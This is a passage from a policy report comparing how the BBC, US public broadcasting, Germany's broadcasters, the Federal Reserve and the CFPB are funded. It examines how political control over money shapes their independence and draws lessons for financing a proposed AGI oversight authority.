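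Canceling programs also makes it harder for Congress to pass future spending bills. Most spending bills need votes from both parties in the Senate, and senators trade support for each other's priorities. If a president can later cancel the opposing party's priorities, that party has less reason to vote for the bill, and shutdowns become more likely.

### What self-financing protects

Self-financing protects a body against a pocket rescission if its money has no expiration date, because the maneuver works only when the withheld funds expire. The Federal Reserve's earnings do not lapse on September 30, and neither do the CFPB's balances or the fees that the Comptroller's office collects from banks. If a president withheld such money for a year, it would still be available afterward, including to the next president.

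The budget office can also delay spending. It normally apportions standing appropriations and fee income as well as annual money, so it can release them slowly or attach conditions. In February 2025 Trump ordered the office to adjust the apportionments of independent regulators to fit his priorities, as far as the law allowed. An agency escapes this control only if its statute exempts it. Congress wrote such exemptions for the CFPB and the Comptroller's office, and a drafter who copied only their source of income would leave the exemption out.

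The Impoundment Control Act can also apply to money provided outside the annual spending bills. In October 2026, GAO reviewed the EPA's handling of grants under the 2022 climate law in a decision titled *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. But the Act works poorly for money that never expires, because neither the agency nor a court has a date by which it must act, and a delay can last for years.

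It also matters who holds the money. An agency with an account at the Treasury needs the Treasury to make its payments, whereas the Federal Reserve can make its own. Moving money to a private bank may not stop the executive from blocking it. The Biden administration placed $20 billion in climate grants at Citibank for eight organizations to draw on. In February 2025 the Trump administration got the bank to freeze the accounts, and the organizations had to sue for access to money the government had already awarded.

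The executive can also stop money before it reaches an agency. A regulator that needs a new rule to raise its fees may have to send that rule to the White House for review. Where the law provides money only when the agency's head requests it, as at the CFPB, the head can leave the agency without funds by not asking, without any impoundment.

A statute can close several of these gaps by giving a body money that does not expire, an exemption from apportionment and an automatic payment into an account it controls, but it cannot make an unwilling head spend the money. For an AGI authority, even a short delay could do lasting damage. If the budget office held back the money for testing a new model for six months, the company could release the model before the inspectors started work, and a court order restoring the money in full would come too late.

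## Public broadcasters and two ways to keep funding at arm's length

A public broadcaster reports on the politicians who decide how much money it gets. Britain and the United States tried to reduce that control by taking the money out of annual budget negotiations. Britain charges households directly and fixes the fee for several years at a time, while the United States granted money two years before broadcasters needed it. Germany asks independent experts to work out the amount.

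### Who sets the BBC licence fee

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) gets most of its money from a licence fee of £180 a year, which households must pay if they watch live television on any channel or use the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer. Watching without a licence is a crime that carries a fine, and courts occasionally jail people who do not pay it.

The BBC collects the licence fee, but the culture secretary sets its level by regulation under the Communications Act 2003. The regulation stands unless Parliament votes to annul it. The BBC passes the receipts to the Treasury, and Parliament votes an equal sum back to it each year. On paper the BBC depends on this annual appropriation, but in practice nobody bargains over it, because the government has promised in a formal agreement to hand over the full amount.

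That agreement accompanies a royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice, usually for about ten years. Parliament debates a new charter, but ministers do not need its approval. Under the current charter, which expires on December 31, 2027, ministers fix the fee for five or six years at a time. *Britain’s Story* (2025), a UK government consultation paper on the next charter, describes this arrangement as a protection for the BBC's independence. A minister angry about a documentary cannot easily cut next year's money. But every few years the BBC's leaders have to negotiate with a government that their journalists are covering.

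### The settlements of 2010, 2015 and 2022

| Announced | The fee | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Freeze at £145.50 until 2017 | The BBC pays for the World Service, most of the Welsh-language channel S4C, rural broadband and local television |
| July 2015 | Rises with inflation from 2017 | The BBC takes over the cost of free licences for people over 75; its broadband payments end by 2020 |
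| January 2022 | Freeze at £159 for two years, then rises with inflation until 2027 | The licence fee becomes S4C's only source of public money |

The culture secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and the BBC's director-general, Mark Thompson, reached the 2010 deal within days, as the government was finishing a round of spending cuts. Ministers had first wanted the BBC to pay for older people's free licences, which cost more than £500 million a year. The BBC's leaders resisted and instead accepted about £340 million a year of other costs. These included the World Service, which broadcasts abroad and which the Foreign Office had previously funded, and rural broadband, which had little to do with broadcasting. Together with the licence fee freeze, these costs amounted to a real cut of about 16 percent.

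In February 2015 a House of Commons committee concluded that ministers should never negotiate the fee this way again. It wanted an open process in which the public had a say and Parliament could debate the result. The committee's chairman, John Whittingdale, became culture secretary three months later, and in July he announced another deal that the government and the BBC had reached privately in about a week.

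This time the BBC did take on the free licences. It expected them to cost £745 million a year by 2021, about a fifth of its spending on services. In return, ministers agreed to let the fee rise with inflation and to charge people who watched BBC programs only on iPlayer. Parliament then gave the BBC the power to decide who would keep a free licence. Since August 2020 the BBC has limited free licences to people over 75 who receive pension credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. About three million households had to start paying, and they directed much of their anger at the BBC instead of the ministers who had stopped funding the free licences.

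Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary in 2022, presented her freeze as help with the cost of living. Inflation passed 11 percent that autumn, so the freeze cost the BBC far more than anyone had planned. When the increases resumed in 2024, the agreed formula still left ministers room to choose the measure of inflation. Another culture secretary, Lucy Frazer, used a lower measure than the BBC had expected, and the fee rose by 6.7 percent instead of about 9 percent.

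The UK government says the BBC's licence fee income has fallen by more than 30 percent in real terms over the past decade. Most of the loss came from a fee that lagged behind prices and from the end of government payments for the over-75s. Since 2010 the fee has risen by 24 percent, while consumer prices have risen by more than half. Competition from Netflix and YouTube, which is often blamed, explains less of the loss, because the number of licences fell by only about 8 percent between 2014 and 2024.

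In 2010 and 2015 the Treasury mainly wanted savings, and it was convenient to have the BBC take on costs that ministers no longer wanted to pay. None of the three settlements proves that ministers were punishing the BBC for its reporting, but a director-general who expects another such negotiation still has a reason to avoid upsetting the government.

### The review of the charter

The next settlement will come with the new charter, which takes effect on January 1, 2028. When the government opened its review on December 16, 2025, it faced a shrinking number of payers. The number of households with a licence had fallen from 26.2 million in 2017 to 23.8 million. The share of households that needed a licence but did not have one had risen from about 6 percent in 2015 to more than 12 percent.

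The government asked the public about advertising, subscriptions for some programs and a wider licence fee. It ruled out a new tax on households, funding from general taxation and a levy on the revenues of streaming companies. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, ruled out those three options again before a Commons committee on July 13, 2026, but left open a licence fee for people who watch only on-demand services, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

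Many respondents would prefer to charge every household. The Media Reform Coalition's *Submission to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Select Committee* (2026) proposes a "Public Media Levy" on all households and would turn the BBC into a mutual owned by the public. The British Academy's *submission to CMS Committee call for evidence on BBC Charter review inquiry* (2026) notes that most other countries have replaced their licence fees with general taxation or a household levy, and considers a levy with discounts for poorer households the closest substitute for the present fee. The fee raised £3.8 billion in 2024. Raising the same amount from Britain's roughly 28.5 million households would cost each about £133 before any discounts, compared with £180 now. Several million households would also have to pay for the first time.

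Charging people who stream would have a similar effect while keeping the name of the licence fee. In November 2026 the *Sunday Times* reported a proposal to require a licence from anyone who uses Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ or several similar services, but not YouTube. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimated that this could raise another £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). At £180 each, raising that much would take nearly nine million new payers, but only about five million households have no licence now. The estimate therefore looks high, unless it also counts households that would otherwise stop paying.

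More than 600,000 people signed a petition against the idea (Hibbs, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*, 2026). Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, asked why the government should interfere if a family would rather spend its money on Netflix. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he had not decided. Even a former culture minister was "open-mouthed" that the government had let its opponents take control of the debate (PoliticsHome, *Government Handling of BBC Funding Story Is "Mind Boggling", Says Ex-Culture Minister*, 2026).

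The US State Department then objected that the charge would discriminate against American companies, as ABC News reported in *The US opposes a proposal to change the way the BBC is funded* (2026). Nearly all the services on the reported list are American. But viewers would pay the fee, not the companies, and they already need a licence to watch live sport on Amazon or Netflix. YouTube, which the charge would not cover, is also American. The objection still matters because Britain may have to weigh its broadcaster's income against its trade with the United States. The US president is also suing the BBC for $10 billion over how it edited one of his speeches.

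The argument over who should pay for the BBC has drawn attention away from who makes the decisions about it. The government wants to keep setting the fee, though it may publish more about how it does so and what evidence the BBC must supply. Chivers's *A blueprint for permanent decline* (2026) criticizes the government's combined control over the fee, the charter and appointments. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), by a cross-party group of MPs, calls for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board. In the House of Lords, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) recommends that any new duties come with enough money to carry them out, or with an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere. A binding rule of that kind would have prevented much of what happened in 2010 and 2015.

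### Why Congress paid for public broadcasting in advance

American public broadcasting is a network of local stations that raise much of their own money. In 1967 a commission funded by the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, proposed supporting them with a tax on new television sets, so that broadcasters would not have to ask Congress for money every year. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) that autumn to pass federal money to the stations, but rejected the tax and funded the CPB through annual appropriations.

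President Nixon soon showed why the commission had been worried. His aides thought public television's news programs were hostile to him, and in June 1972 he vetoed a bill that would have authorized two years of funding for the CPB. The CPB's chairman and president both resigned within months. In 1975 Congress passed a law to provide longer-term funding, and it began to appropriate the CPB's money two years ahead.

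The budget law for 2024, for example, contained $535 million for the CPB to use in 2026. The delay was meant to separate decisions about money from arguments over current programs. If a program about abortion or a war offended a member of Congress, the next budget vote would affect the CPB only two years later, when the program was probably forgotten. The delay also gave stations time to plan series and raise matching donations. A legal formula further separated Congress from the programs by sending most of the money to local stations and allowing the CPB to keep no more than 5 percent for administration.

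The president still chose the CPB's board, with the Senate's consent, and Congress could still take back money it had promised. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut the funding already granted for the next two years by about 15 percent. President Trump proposed ending the CPB's funding in every budget of his first term, and Congress refused each time. The CPB survived for decades partly because members of both parties liked their local stations, so it is hard to say how much the advance funding helped.

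### The vote to cancel it

In May 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies and the CPB to stop funding the two national networks, National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS). In the order, he accused them of bias and argued that government funding was outdated because Americans had many other sources of news. Folkenflik (2026) reported in *A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences* that the networks deny being biased.

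In June the president asked Congress to cancel the CPB's money for 2026 and 2027, and Congress did so in the $9 billion rescission law. The House passed a first version by 214 to 212. The Senate approved an amended bill on July 17 by 51 to 48. Two Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, voted against it. The House agreed the next day by 216 to 213, and Trump signed it on July 24. Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding, How Will Public Media in the U.S. Survive?* describes the result as the biggest victory in a conservative campaign of almost sixty years.

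Supporters of the bill also cited the national debt, although $1.1 billion was a tiny fraction of federal spending. Opponents mostly talked about rural stations, which carry emergency warnings in places with few other local broadcasters. The day before the Senate voted, a large earthquake off Alaska triggered a tsunami warning, and Murkowski pointed out that public stations had passed it on.

The same Congress had granted half of this money four months earlier, when the March 2025 spending law included $535 million for the CPB in 2027. That law needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate and got 62. In July a simple majority was enough to cancel the grant, because a president's rescission request bypasses the 60-vote threshold that usually protects standing or advance money.

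Because of the advance appropriation, opponents had to vote to cancel the money rather than let it lapse, and two more defections in either chamber would have saved it. But the two-year schedule also let them remove two years of funding at once. Stations got ten weeks' notice instead of the two years Congress had intended, because the cuts took effect on October 1 (Folkenflik 2025, *'There's been a lot of tears'*).

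### What happened to the stations

The CPB announced on August 1, 2025 that it would wind down, and its board voted to dissolve it the following January. The networks that had caused the political anger lost far less than the stations that carried their programs. NPR had received less than 2 percent of its revenue directly from the federal government, according to Folkenflik's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (2026). Public radio stations got an average of 8 to 10 percent of their budgets from federal money, public television stations got more, and rural stations with few donors depended on it most.

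More than 500 people in public media lost their jobs in the first year. PBS laid off 15 percent of its staff. South Dakota Public Broadcasting dismissed seven of its eleven journalists and canceled its weekly public affairs show. To keep its state funding, it had promised to continue covering the legislature and high-school sports, so the newsroom was the easiest place to cut. The promise it made to keep one politically controlled source of income influenced what it cut when it lost another.

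Then donations rose. South Dakota's station collected a record $8 million and rehired the show's host as a podcaster. KSUT, a small station in Colorado that had lost 20 percent of its income, raised enough to avoid cuts and buy solar panels. WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, lost about half its budget because the state also stopped funding it, but its members gave 40 percent more than usual. NPR had 242 member stations in July 2026, only two fewer than a year earlier.

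Critics of federal funding can fairly say that audiences who valued these stations were willing to pay for them. But Folkenflik, an NPR reporter writing about his own employer, also found that some stations had relied on emergency grants from foundations, and the president of KCRW in Los Angeles said that donations were already falling back toward their old level. One good year after a shock is weak evidence that donors in a poor rural county will support a newsroom for decades.

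In March 2026 NPR and several stations won their lawsuit against Trump's order. Federal agencies may therefore send public media whatever money Congress authorizes, and Congress has restored some aid to stations that serve Native American tribes. The courts could stop the president from cutting off broadcasters' funding over their views, but the ruling did not bring back the $1.1 billion, which Congress had canceled by an ordinary law.

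### Germany's commission of experts

German courts have gone further. The country's constitution guarantees freedom of broadcasting, and its drafters had good reason to fear state control of radio after the Nazi period. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this freedom extends to the broadcasters' funding, so politicians may make general media policy but may not use the size of the broadcasters' income to influence programs.

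The money comes from a monthly charge, which almost every household has paid since 2013, whether or not it owns a television. It raised about €8.72 billion in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). The public broadcasters, chiefly ARD and ZDF, first report how much they expect to need. A commission known by its German initials, KEF, then checks whether their plans fall within their legal task and whether they could do the work more cheaply. Its 16 members are independent experts, one chosen by each German state. KEF recommends an amount, which all 16 states must approve in a treaty. They may depart from the recommendation only for reasons they can explain and defend, mainly that the charge would be too heavy for households.

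In 2020 KEF recommended raising the charge from €17.50 to €18.36 a month. Fifteen states approved the increase. In Saxony-Anhalt, which has under 3 percent of Germany's population, the largest governing party and the far-right opposition both opposed it. The state's premier withdrew the bill before parliament could vote it down, which stopped the increase for the whole country.

The broadcasters went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in July 2021 that Saxony-Anhalt had violated their broadcasting freedom. The judges held that only all the states together could depart from KEF's figure, and that they would have to justify doing so. The court then put the increase into effect itself, but the broadcasters had already gone without the extra money for more than six months. No British or American broadcaster has a comparable remedy.

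Three years later the conflict returned, and this time several states refused to adopt KEF's recommendation of €18.94 from January 2025 (Jäckel, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz*, 2026). ARD and ZDF sued again. In early 2026 KEF lowered its figure to €18.64 from 2027, but the states have not adopted that either, so the charge will stay at €18.36 into the new year, according to SatelliFax's *Karlsruhe verschiebt Urteil zum Rundfunkbeitrag erneut* (2026). The difference between €18.36 and €18.94 amounts to roughly €275 million a year.

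At a hearing in June 2026, the court considered whether KEF may lower a recommendation and whether the states violate broadcasting freedom by ignoring a recommendation. Observers expected a ruling in 2025 and then in 2026, but the court now plans to rule in the first quarter of 2027. The lower figure weakens the broadcasters' claim that they needed the full increase. It also gives politicians a reason to delay, if KEF may lower its recommendation after the states have waited.

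The states have discussed a reform under which a recommendation would take effect unless enough of them objected. A state that did nothing would then be accepting the increase instead of blocking it. Individual states have so far stopped the plan.

### The case for letting governments decide

Elected politicians have a strong claim to set a charge that people must pay. A British household that watches only commercial channels still needs a television licence, and it can be prosecuted if it refuses to buy one. About 75 percent of people prosecuted for evasion are women. Apart from a few concessions, the fee is the same regardless of income. Britain's statistics office has classified it as a tax since 2006, and the country fought a civil war partly over whether a ruler could collect money without Parliament's approval.

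A broadcaster that set its own fee would have little reason to stop raising it. It can always think of another worthwhile drama or local news service, and it does not have to weigh the expense against hospital funding or a family's heating bill. The BBC's own supporters in Parliament accuse it of wasting money by outbidding commercial rivals for American series such as *Suits*. A panel of experts could restrain such spending, but voters who thought the panel too generous could not remove it. When the German court imposed a fee increase that a state parliament was about to reject, it made that parliament's consent look like a formality.

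These are good reasons for a government to decide who pays and to refuse an increase that households cannot afford, but they do not justify what British ministers did in 2010 and 2015. Ministers used a charge that people had paid for broadcasting to cover costs elsewhere in the government's budget, after talks that the public learned about only when they were over. The German rule is better because politicians who refuse money must give a reason that concerns the people paying, and a court can check it.

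### Which threats each design stopped

The licence fee has protected the BBC well against a sudden loss of income. No British government has been able to close the BBC by missing a budget deadline, and even the harshest settlement left it with billions of pounds. The fee protects less well against gradual loss, because it stays the same while prices rise unless ministers raise it. Ministers can therefore cut the BBC's real income without voting for a cut.

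In the United States, advance appropriations shielded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) from a president's veto or a late budget, because the next year's money had already become law. They did not protect the CPB once a president and a bare majority in both chambers wanted to eliminate it. The stations that did best afterward did so because of their donors, which suggests that several independent sources of income protected them more than the two-year funding schedule did. But a regulator can hardly rely on donors, since those most interested in its work would be the companies it supervises.

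Germany's design protects broadcasters against funding refusals that politicians cannot explain, and it is the only one of the three that a court has enforced. But it works slowly and depends on a constitutional right of broadcasters that inspectors of AI companies lack. A legislature could still ask an independent commission to estimate the cost of the inspectors' work, but the estimate would only be advice unless the law made it take effect automatically when politicians failed to act.

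## How the Federal Reserve pays for itself, and what happened when it lost money

The Federal Reserve pays for itself with interest from bonds that it bought with money it created, so it doesn't need households to pay a charge or experts to estimate its costs. The interest usually leaves a large profit for the Treasury, but the Federal Reserve ran at a loss from September 2022 until late 2025. This was the most severe American test of what happens when a self-financing body's income doesn't cover its expenses.

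### From bond interest to the Treasury

The Federal Reserve consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which hold its bonds. A Reserve Bank pays for a bond by adding the price to the account that the seller's commercial bank keeps at the Reserve Bank. Economists call the money in these accounts reserves. The Reserve Bank collects interest on the bond and pays the commercial bank interest on its reserves. The Reserve Banks also pay interest on money they borrow overnight, now mostly from foreign central banks. They pay no interest on banknotes or on the account where the Treasury keeps its cash.

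The Reserve Banks first use the interest they keep to cover the system's running costs. They then pay dividends to the commercial banks that belong to the system. Each member must buy Reserve Bank stock worth 3 percent of its own capital and surplus, which it cannot sell and which pays up to 6 percent a year. The Reserve Banks may then keep a small cushion, called the surplus. The law caps this cushion at $6.785 billion, and Congress has lowered the cap to help pay for unrelated laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening* explains. The Reserve Banks send the rest to the Treasury as a remittance, which reached $109 billion in 2021.

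Half-year accounts from the Federal Reserve (2026) allow a comparison of the same calculation in loss and in profit.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest earned | 77.3 | 84.8 |
| Interest paid | −89.1 | −65.4 |
| Other income | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Running the Reserve Banks | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Running the Board and issuing banknotes | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | −0.2 | −0.2 |
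| **Profit or loss** | **−13.8** | **14.1** |
| Dividends | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| **Left for the Treasury** | **−14.7** | **13.2** |

Interest payments fell by $23.7 billion, which accounts for most of the Federal Reserve's $27.9 billion swing from loss to profit. Changes in spending on staff and buildings had almost no effect. Member banks received their dividends in both periods, even though the system lost money in the first.

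The Treasury received $5.2 billion of the $13.2 billion in 2026, because the other $8 billion went toward covering earlier losses. It had also received $3.2 billion in the first half of 2025. Each Reserve Bank settles its own account with the Treasury, so a profitable one pays even if the system as a whole is losing money.

### How the Board charges the Reserve Banks

The Federal Reserve Act lets the Board levy a charge on the Reserve Banks every six months to cover its expected expenses. The Board has no bond portfolio of its own to provide income. Each Reserve Bank pays in proportion to its capital and surplus. Based on figures for September 2026, New York would pay about 32 percent of the total and Minneapolis 0.6 percent.

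The Board sets its own budget and has the final say on the Reserve Banks' budgets. The levy doesn't shrink when the system loses money. The Board's expenses and the cost of banknotes together rose by 38 percent between the two periods in the table. In a profitable year, each extra dollar of spending means a dollar less for the Treasury, which cannot refuse the spending.

### Why the interest bill overtook the income

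After the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve bought so many bonds that its balance sheet almost doubled to $8.9 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Most of those bonds paid low, fixed rates for many years. In June 2026, nearly three-quarters of its residential mortgage-backed securities still had interest rates of 2.5 percent or less. The Federal Reserve paid for the bonds with reserves, on which it pays interest at a rate the Board can change at any time. When inflation surged, it raised short-term rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5.25 percent by July 2023, which increased its own interest bill.

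The Federal Reserve's yearly profit is roughly *yA − iL − C*, where *A* is the securities it holds, *y* is their average return, *L* is the money on which it pays interest, *i* is the rate it pays and *C* is its other costs. In round numbers for the first half of 2026, *A* was $6.5 trillion, *y* was 2.6 percent, *L* was $3.5 trillion and *C* was $11 billion a year. The securities earned about $169 billion a year, so the Federal Reserve would break even with *i* at about 4.5 percent. It was paying about 3.6 percent. For most of 2023 it paid more than 5 percent, on more than $5 trillion.

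The Federal Reserve lost $114.6 billion in 2023, $77.5 billion in 2024 and $19.6 billion in 2025. These are comprehensive losses, so they include changes in the estimated cost of staff pensions and other benefits, which added $0.8 billion to the 2025 loss. Other published totals, such as $77.6 billion for 2024 and $18.7 billion for 2025, use slightly different measures.

Interest rate cuts were the main reason the losses ended. Derby of Reuters found that the Federal Reserve's interest payments exceeded its interest income by $68 billion in 2024 but only $12.1 billion in 2025. The Federal Reserve was also replacing old bonds with ones that paid more. Its Treasury securities returned an average of 2.76 percent in the first half of 2026, up from 2.39 percent a year earlier.

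### The deferred asset

A private company subtracts its losses from its capital, and if the capital runs out it may have to close or find new investors. The Federal Reserve instead adds its losses to a running total called the deferred asset, which is the amount of future profit the Reserve Banks must earn before their payments to the Treasury resume in full. If a Reserve Bank loses $10 million one week and the next week earns $4 million that would otherwise go to the Treasury, its deferred asset rises to $10 million and then falls to $6 million. The Treasury gets nothing from that bank until the deferred asset reaches zero.

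The Federal Reserve records its accumulated losses as a "deferred asset," although nobody owes it this money. On September 9, 2026, the system had $47.7 billion of capital and a deferred asset of $232.9 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2026). If it had subtracted its losses from its capital, as a company does, its capital would have been about $185 billion below zero.

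The total is larger than the losses of 2023 to 2025 because it also includes losses from late 2022, the dividends, and the money that profitable Reserve Banks sent to the Treasury. New York accounts for $134.9 billion of it. Atlanta, Dallas and St. Louis had no accumulated losses in September and were sending money to the Treasury.

The recovery has been slow and uneven. Reuters' *Fed data suggests central bank has stopped losing money* (2025) reported that the deferred asset had begun to shrink from $243.8 billion in November. Weekly figures in FRED's *Earnings Remittances Due to the U.S. Treasury* (2026) show that it then grew again, to $245.9 billion on January 28, 2026. It fell to about $244 billion by late March and $235.5 billion by June 30, but barely changed between late July and September 9.

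At $8 billion every six months, repayment would take nearly fifteen years. Higher interest rates would lengthen this, and in November 2026 the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* referred to an initial rate increase by the Federal Reserve. On September's balances, a quarter-point rise would add about $8.5 billion a year to the Federal Reserve's interest costs. It would get back a little over $1 billion of this from its short-term Treasury bills.

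### Whether losses can stop a central bank from working

The Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet Developments Report* (2026) states that losses do not affect its ability to conduct monetary policy or pay what it owes. The record since 2022 supports this. The Federal Reserve kept raising rates for ten months after its losses began, although each increase made them worse. It also paid its staff and the banks on time. It cannot run out of dollars, because it pays interest by adding money to the banks' accounts.

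But the power to create money has a limit. The Fed also pays interest on the new reserves, so one year's loss adds to the next year's expenses. At 3.6 percent, the interest on $233 billion of accumulated losses is about $8 billion a year. If such costs grew faster than a central bank's income, it would eventually have to let inflation rise or ask the government for help. A central bank with large debts in a foreign currency faces a greater risk because it cannot create that currency.

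The Federal Reserve is far from this point. Banknotes give it $2.4 trillion of interest-free funding. At 3.6 percent, borrowing that sum would cost about $88 billion a year, eight times its operating costs. As the old bonds mature, this advantage should bring back large profits unless rates rise very sharply.

On June 30, 2026, the market value of the Federal Reserve's domestic securities was also $878 billion below their value in its accounts, because they pay less than new bonds. If the Federal Reserve holds them until they mature, it collects the full amount due, and the cost appears as years of low interest income. Adding the whole paper loss to the deferred asset would therefore count part of the same loss twice.

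The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of central banking, compares the Federal Reserve to a savings and loan association of the 1980s. Those lenders held long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and had to pay depositors rising interest rates. The comparison is accurate about the gamble, but it overlooks that so many of those lenders failed because, unlike the Fed, they could not create money to cover their losses.

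Taxpayers still bear a cost. The Fed's remittances to the Treasury fell close to zero for the first time since 1934 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the government had to borrow more. But the Fed had sent the Treasury $1.36 trillion between 2008 and September 2022, according to Wolf Street's *Fed’s Operating Losses Declined to $19 Billion in 2025*. A fair assessment of the bond purchases would have to include those profits and the effects on jobs and inflation.

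### The campaign against paying banks

The losses were politically awkward because so much of the money went to banks. Wolf Street puts the interest paid on bank reserves in 2025 at $147.7 billion. Senator Rand Paul published a report on the payments, and his committee held a hearing called "The Fed's Big Bank Welfare Program". First Trust's *Congress Is Finally Waking Up to the Fed's Red Ink* (2025) drew investors' attention to the hearing. Another Republican senator, Ted Cruz, argued that ending the payments would save $1 trillion over ten years. In October 2025, the Senate voted by a wide margin against banning them.

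Cruz's figure is close to what the Federal Reserve would pay over ten years at the 2026 rate, but ending the payments would save the government far less. A bank has no reason to lend to another bank for much less than the Federal Reserve pays, so the payments keep short-term interest rates up across the economy. Without them, banks would compete to lend out $3 trillion of reserves, and short-term rates would fall toward zero. To prevent this, the Federal Reserve would have to sell a large share of its bonds at a loss and give up the interest on them, or pay other lenders a similar rate to borrow the money back.

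The critics' better argument is that the payments benefit banks, which collect the interest whether or not they pass it on to depositors. A government could reduce the payments without losing control of interest rates by requiring banks to hold some reserves that earn nothing. The European Central Bank has paid no interest on required reserves since September 2023. Such a requirement works as a tax on banks, so elected politicians should arguably decide on it openly.

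### The headquarters renovation and the inquiry into Powell

The president's attack was over the cost of renovating two Federal Reserve buildings in Washington, which had risen from $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion. The central bank blamed the increase on unexpected problems (Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026)). Because the Federal Reserve funds itself, this increase of almost a third did not need a vote in Congress.

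In January 2026 the Federal Reserve confirmed that prosecutors were investigating its chair, Jerome Powell, over his testimony to Congress about the project, according to Axios' *Trump's DOJ launches criminal investigation of Fed chair Powell* (2026). President Trump had long attacked Powell over interest rates. ABA Journal reported that Powell called the threat of charges "a consequence" of setting rates to benefit the public instead of following the president's preferences.

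One of the prosecutors conceded at a closed hearing in March that they had found no evidence of a crime, according to PBS's *As Trump threatened to fire Powell, federal prosecutors showed up unannounced*. A judge blocked the investigation that month. In April two prosecutors and an investigator arrived unannounced at the building site, where a contractor turned them away.

The inquiry also became an obstacle for the White House, because Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican on the banking committee, was holding up the confirmation of Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell. On April 24 the US attorney in Washington, Jeanine Pirro, closed the inquiry but said she would not hesitate to restart it if the facts justified it. She left the matter to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who had been investigating the costs since the previous summer at Powell's request, WDEZ noted. A 2021 audit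 by the same office had recommended improvements but found no evidence of fraud, according to JURIST's *DOJ drops criminal investigation of Fed chair Jerome Powell*.

The accountability objection has some force here. A committee approving the money each year could have questioned the rising cost much earlier. But prosecutors were investigating testimony, which Congress already had the power to request. The president also could not threaten the Federal Reserve's budget, which may be one reason the pressure took other forms.

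The Fed's losses seem to have hurt its political standing by strengthening existing opponents, without creating many new ones. The timing of the worst attack suggests that losses were not the main source of its trouble. They were largest in 2023, but the attack came after they had almost ended, and it concerned the renovation of a building. The losses did provide material for a hostile hearing and an attempted ban, and the administration later relied on them in a legal argument against funding the CFPB.

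### Warsh and the size of the balance sheet

Campbell (2026) reported in *'We have a task force for that'* that Warsh took over as chair in the spring and announced working groups on five priorities at his first press conference in June. One of his main aims is a smaller balance sheet, which would reduce interest payments to banks and make another run of losses less likely.

Shrinking the balance sheet is difficult. At June's prices, the mortgage-backed securities were worth 84% of their value on the Federal Reserve's books, so selling $100 billion of them, measured at book value, would produce an actual loss of $16 billion. Waiting for them to mature avoids that loss but takes years. The Fed must also leave banks enough reserves to make payments and satisfy regulators. In *To shrink the balance sheet, Fed must move past 2019 fears*, Campbell (2026) recalls how the last pre-pandemic attempt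 disrupted the Treasury market. BMO points out that Warsh cannot decide alone, since some changes require a majority of the Board or of the committee that sets interest rates, and others need a new law.

By September, Warsh had not shrunk the balance sheet. Total assets were $6.74 trillion, slightly more than in May, but their composition had changed. Over twelve months, holdings of Treasury bills grew by $353 billion and holdings of mortgage-backed securities fell by $189 billion. Bills mature within a year, so the income from them soon rises or falls with interest rates. This shift began under Powell, and it protects the Federal Reserve against a repeat of 2022 even if the total never shrinks.

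### Why an ordinary agency could not do this

An agency on an annual appropriation breaks the Antideficiency Act if it commits more money than Congress has provided. An agency funded by fees can spend its savings, but once they run out it must raise its fees, cut its work or, if the law allows, borrow, because it cannot record the shortfall as an asset and keep paying its staff.

The US Postal Service, which pays for nearly all its work by selling postage, lost money for years as people sent fewer letters. In 2012 it reached its $15 billion legal limit on borrowing from the Treasury and missed $11.1 billion in payments for its retirees' health care. Its losses were far smaller than the Federal Reserve's a decade later, but it needed help from Congress, which canceled most of the missed payments in 2022.

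An AGI authority funded by license fees would be in the same position as the Postal Service. If several AI companies merged or left the country, its income could fall while its inspectors had as much work as before. It would need savings or a right to borrow from the Treasury, and the politicians who set its borrowing limit would regain some of the control they gave up by letting it fund itself.

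## How the CFPB's own leadership tried to end its funding

The Federal Reserve kept operating despite its losses, but those losses gave opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), who were by then running the bureau, an argument for cutting off its money. Congress had designed the bureau's funding to withstand hostile legislators, but had given much less thought to what would happen if the bureau's own head refused to collect the money.

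### A ceiling but no floor

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the bureau's director decides how much money it reasonably needs, taking into account what is left over from earlier periods. The Federal Reserve's Board must transfer that amount, up to a yearly ceiling. The ceiling is a percentage, set by Congress, of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. For most of the bureau's history the percentage was 12, which allowed about $734 million in fiscal year 2022 and $823 million in 2025. A director who needs more than the ceiling can report this to the president and the appropriations committees and ask Congress for the rest.

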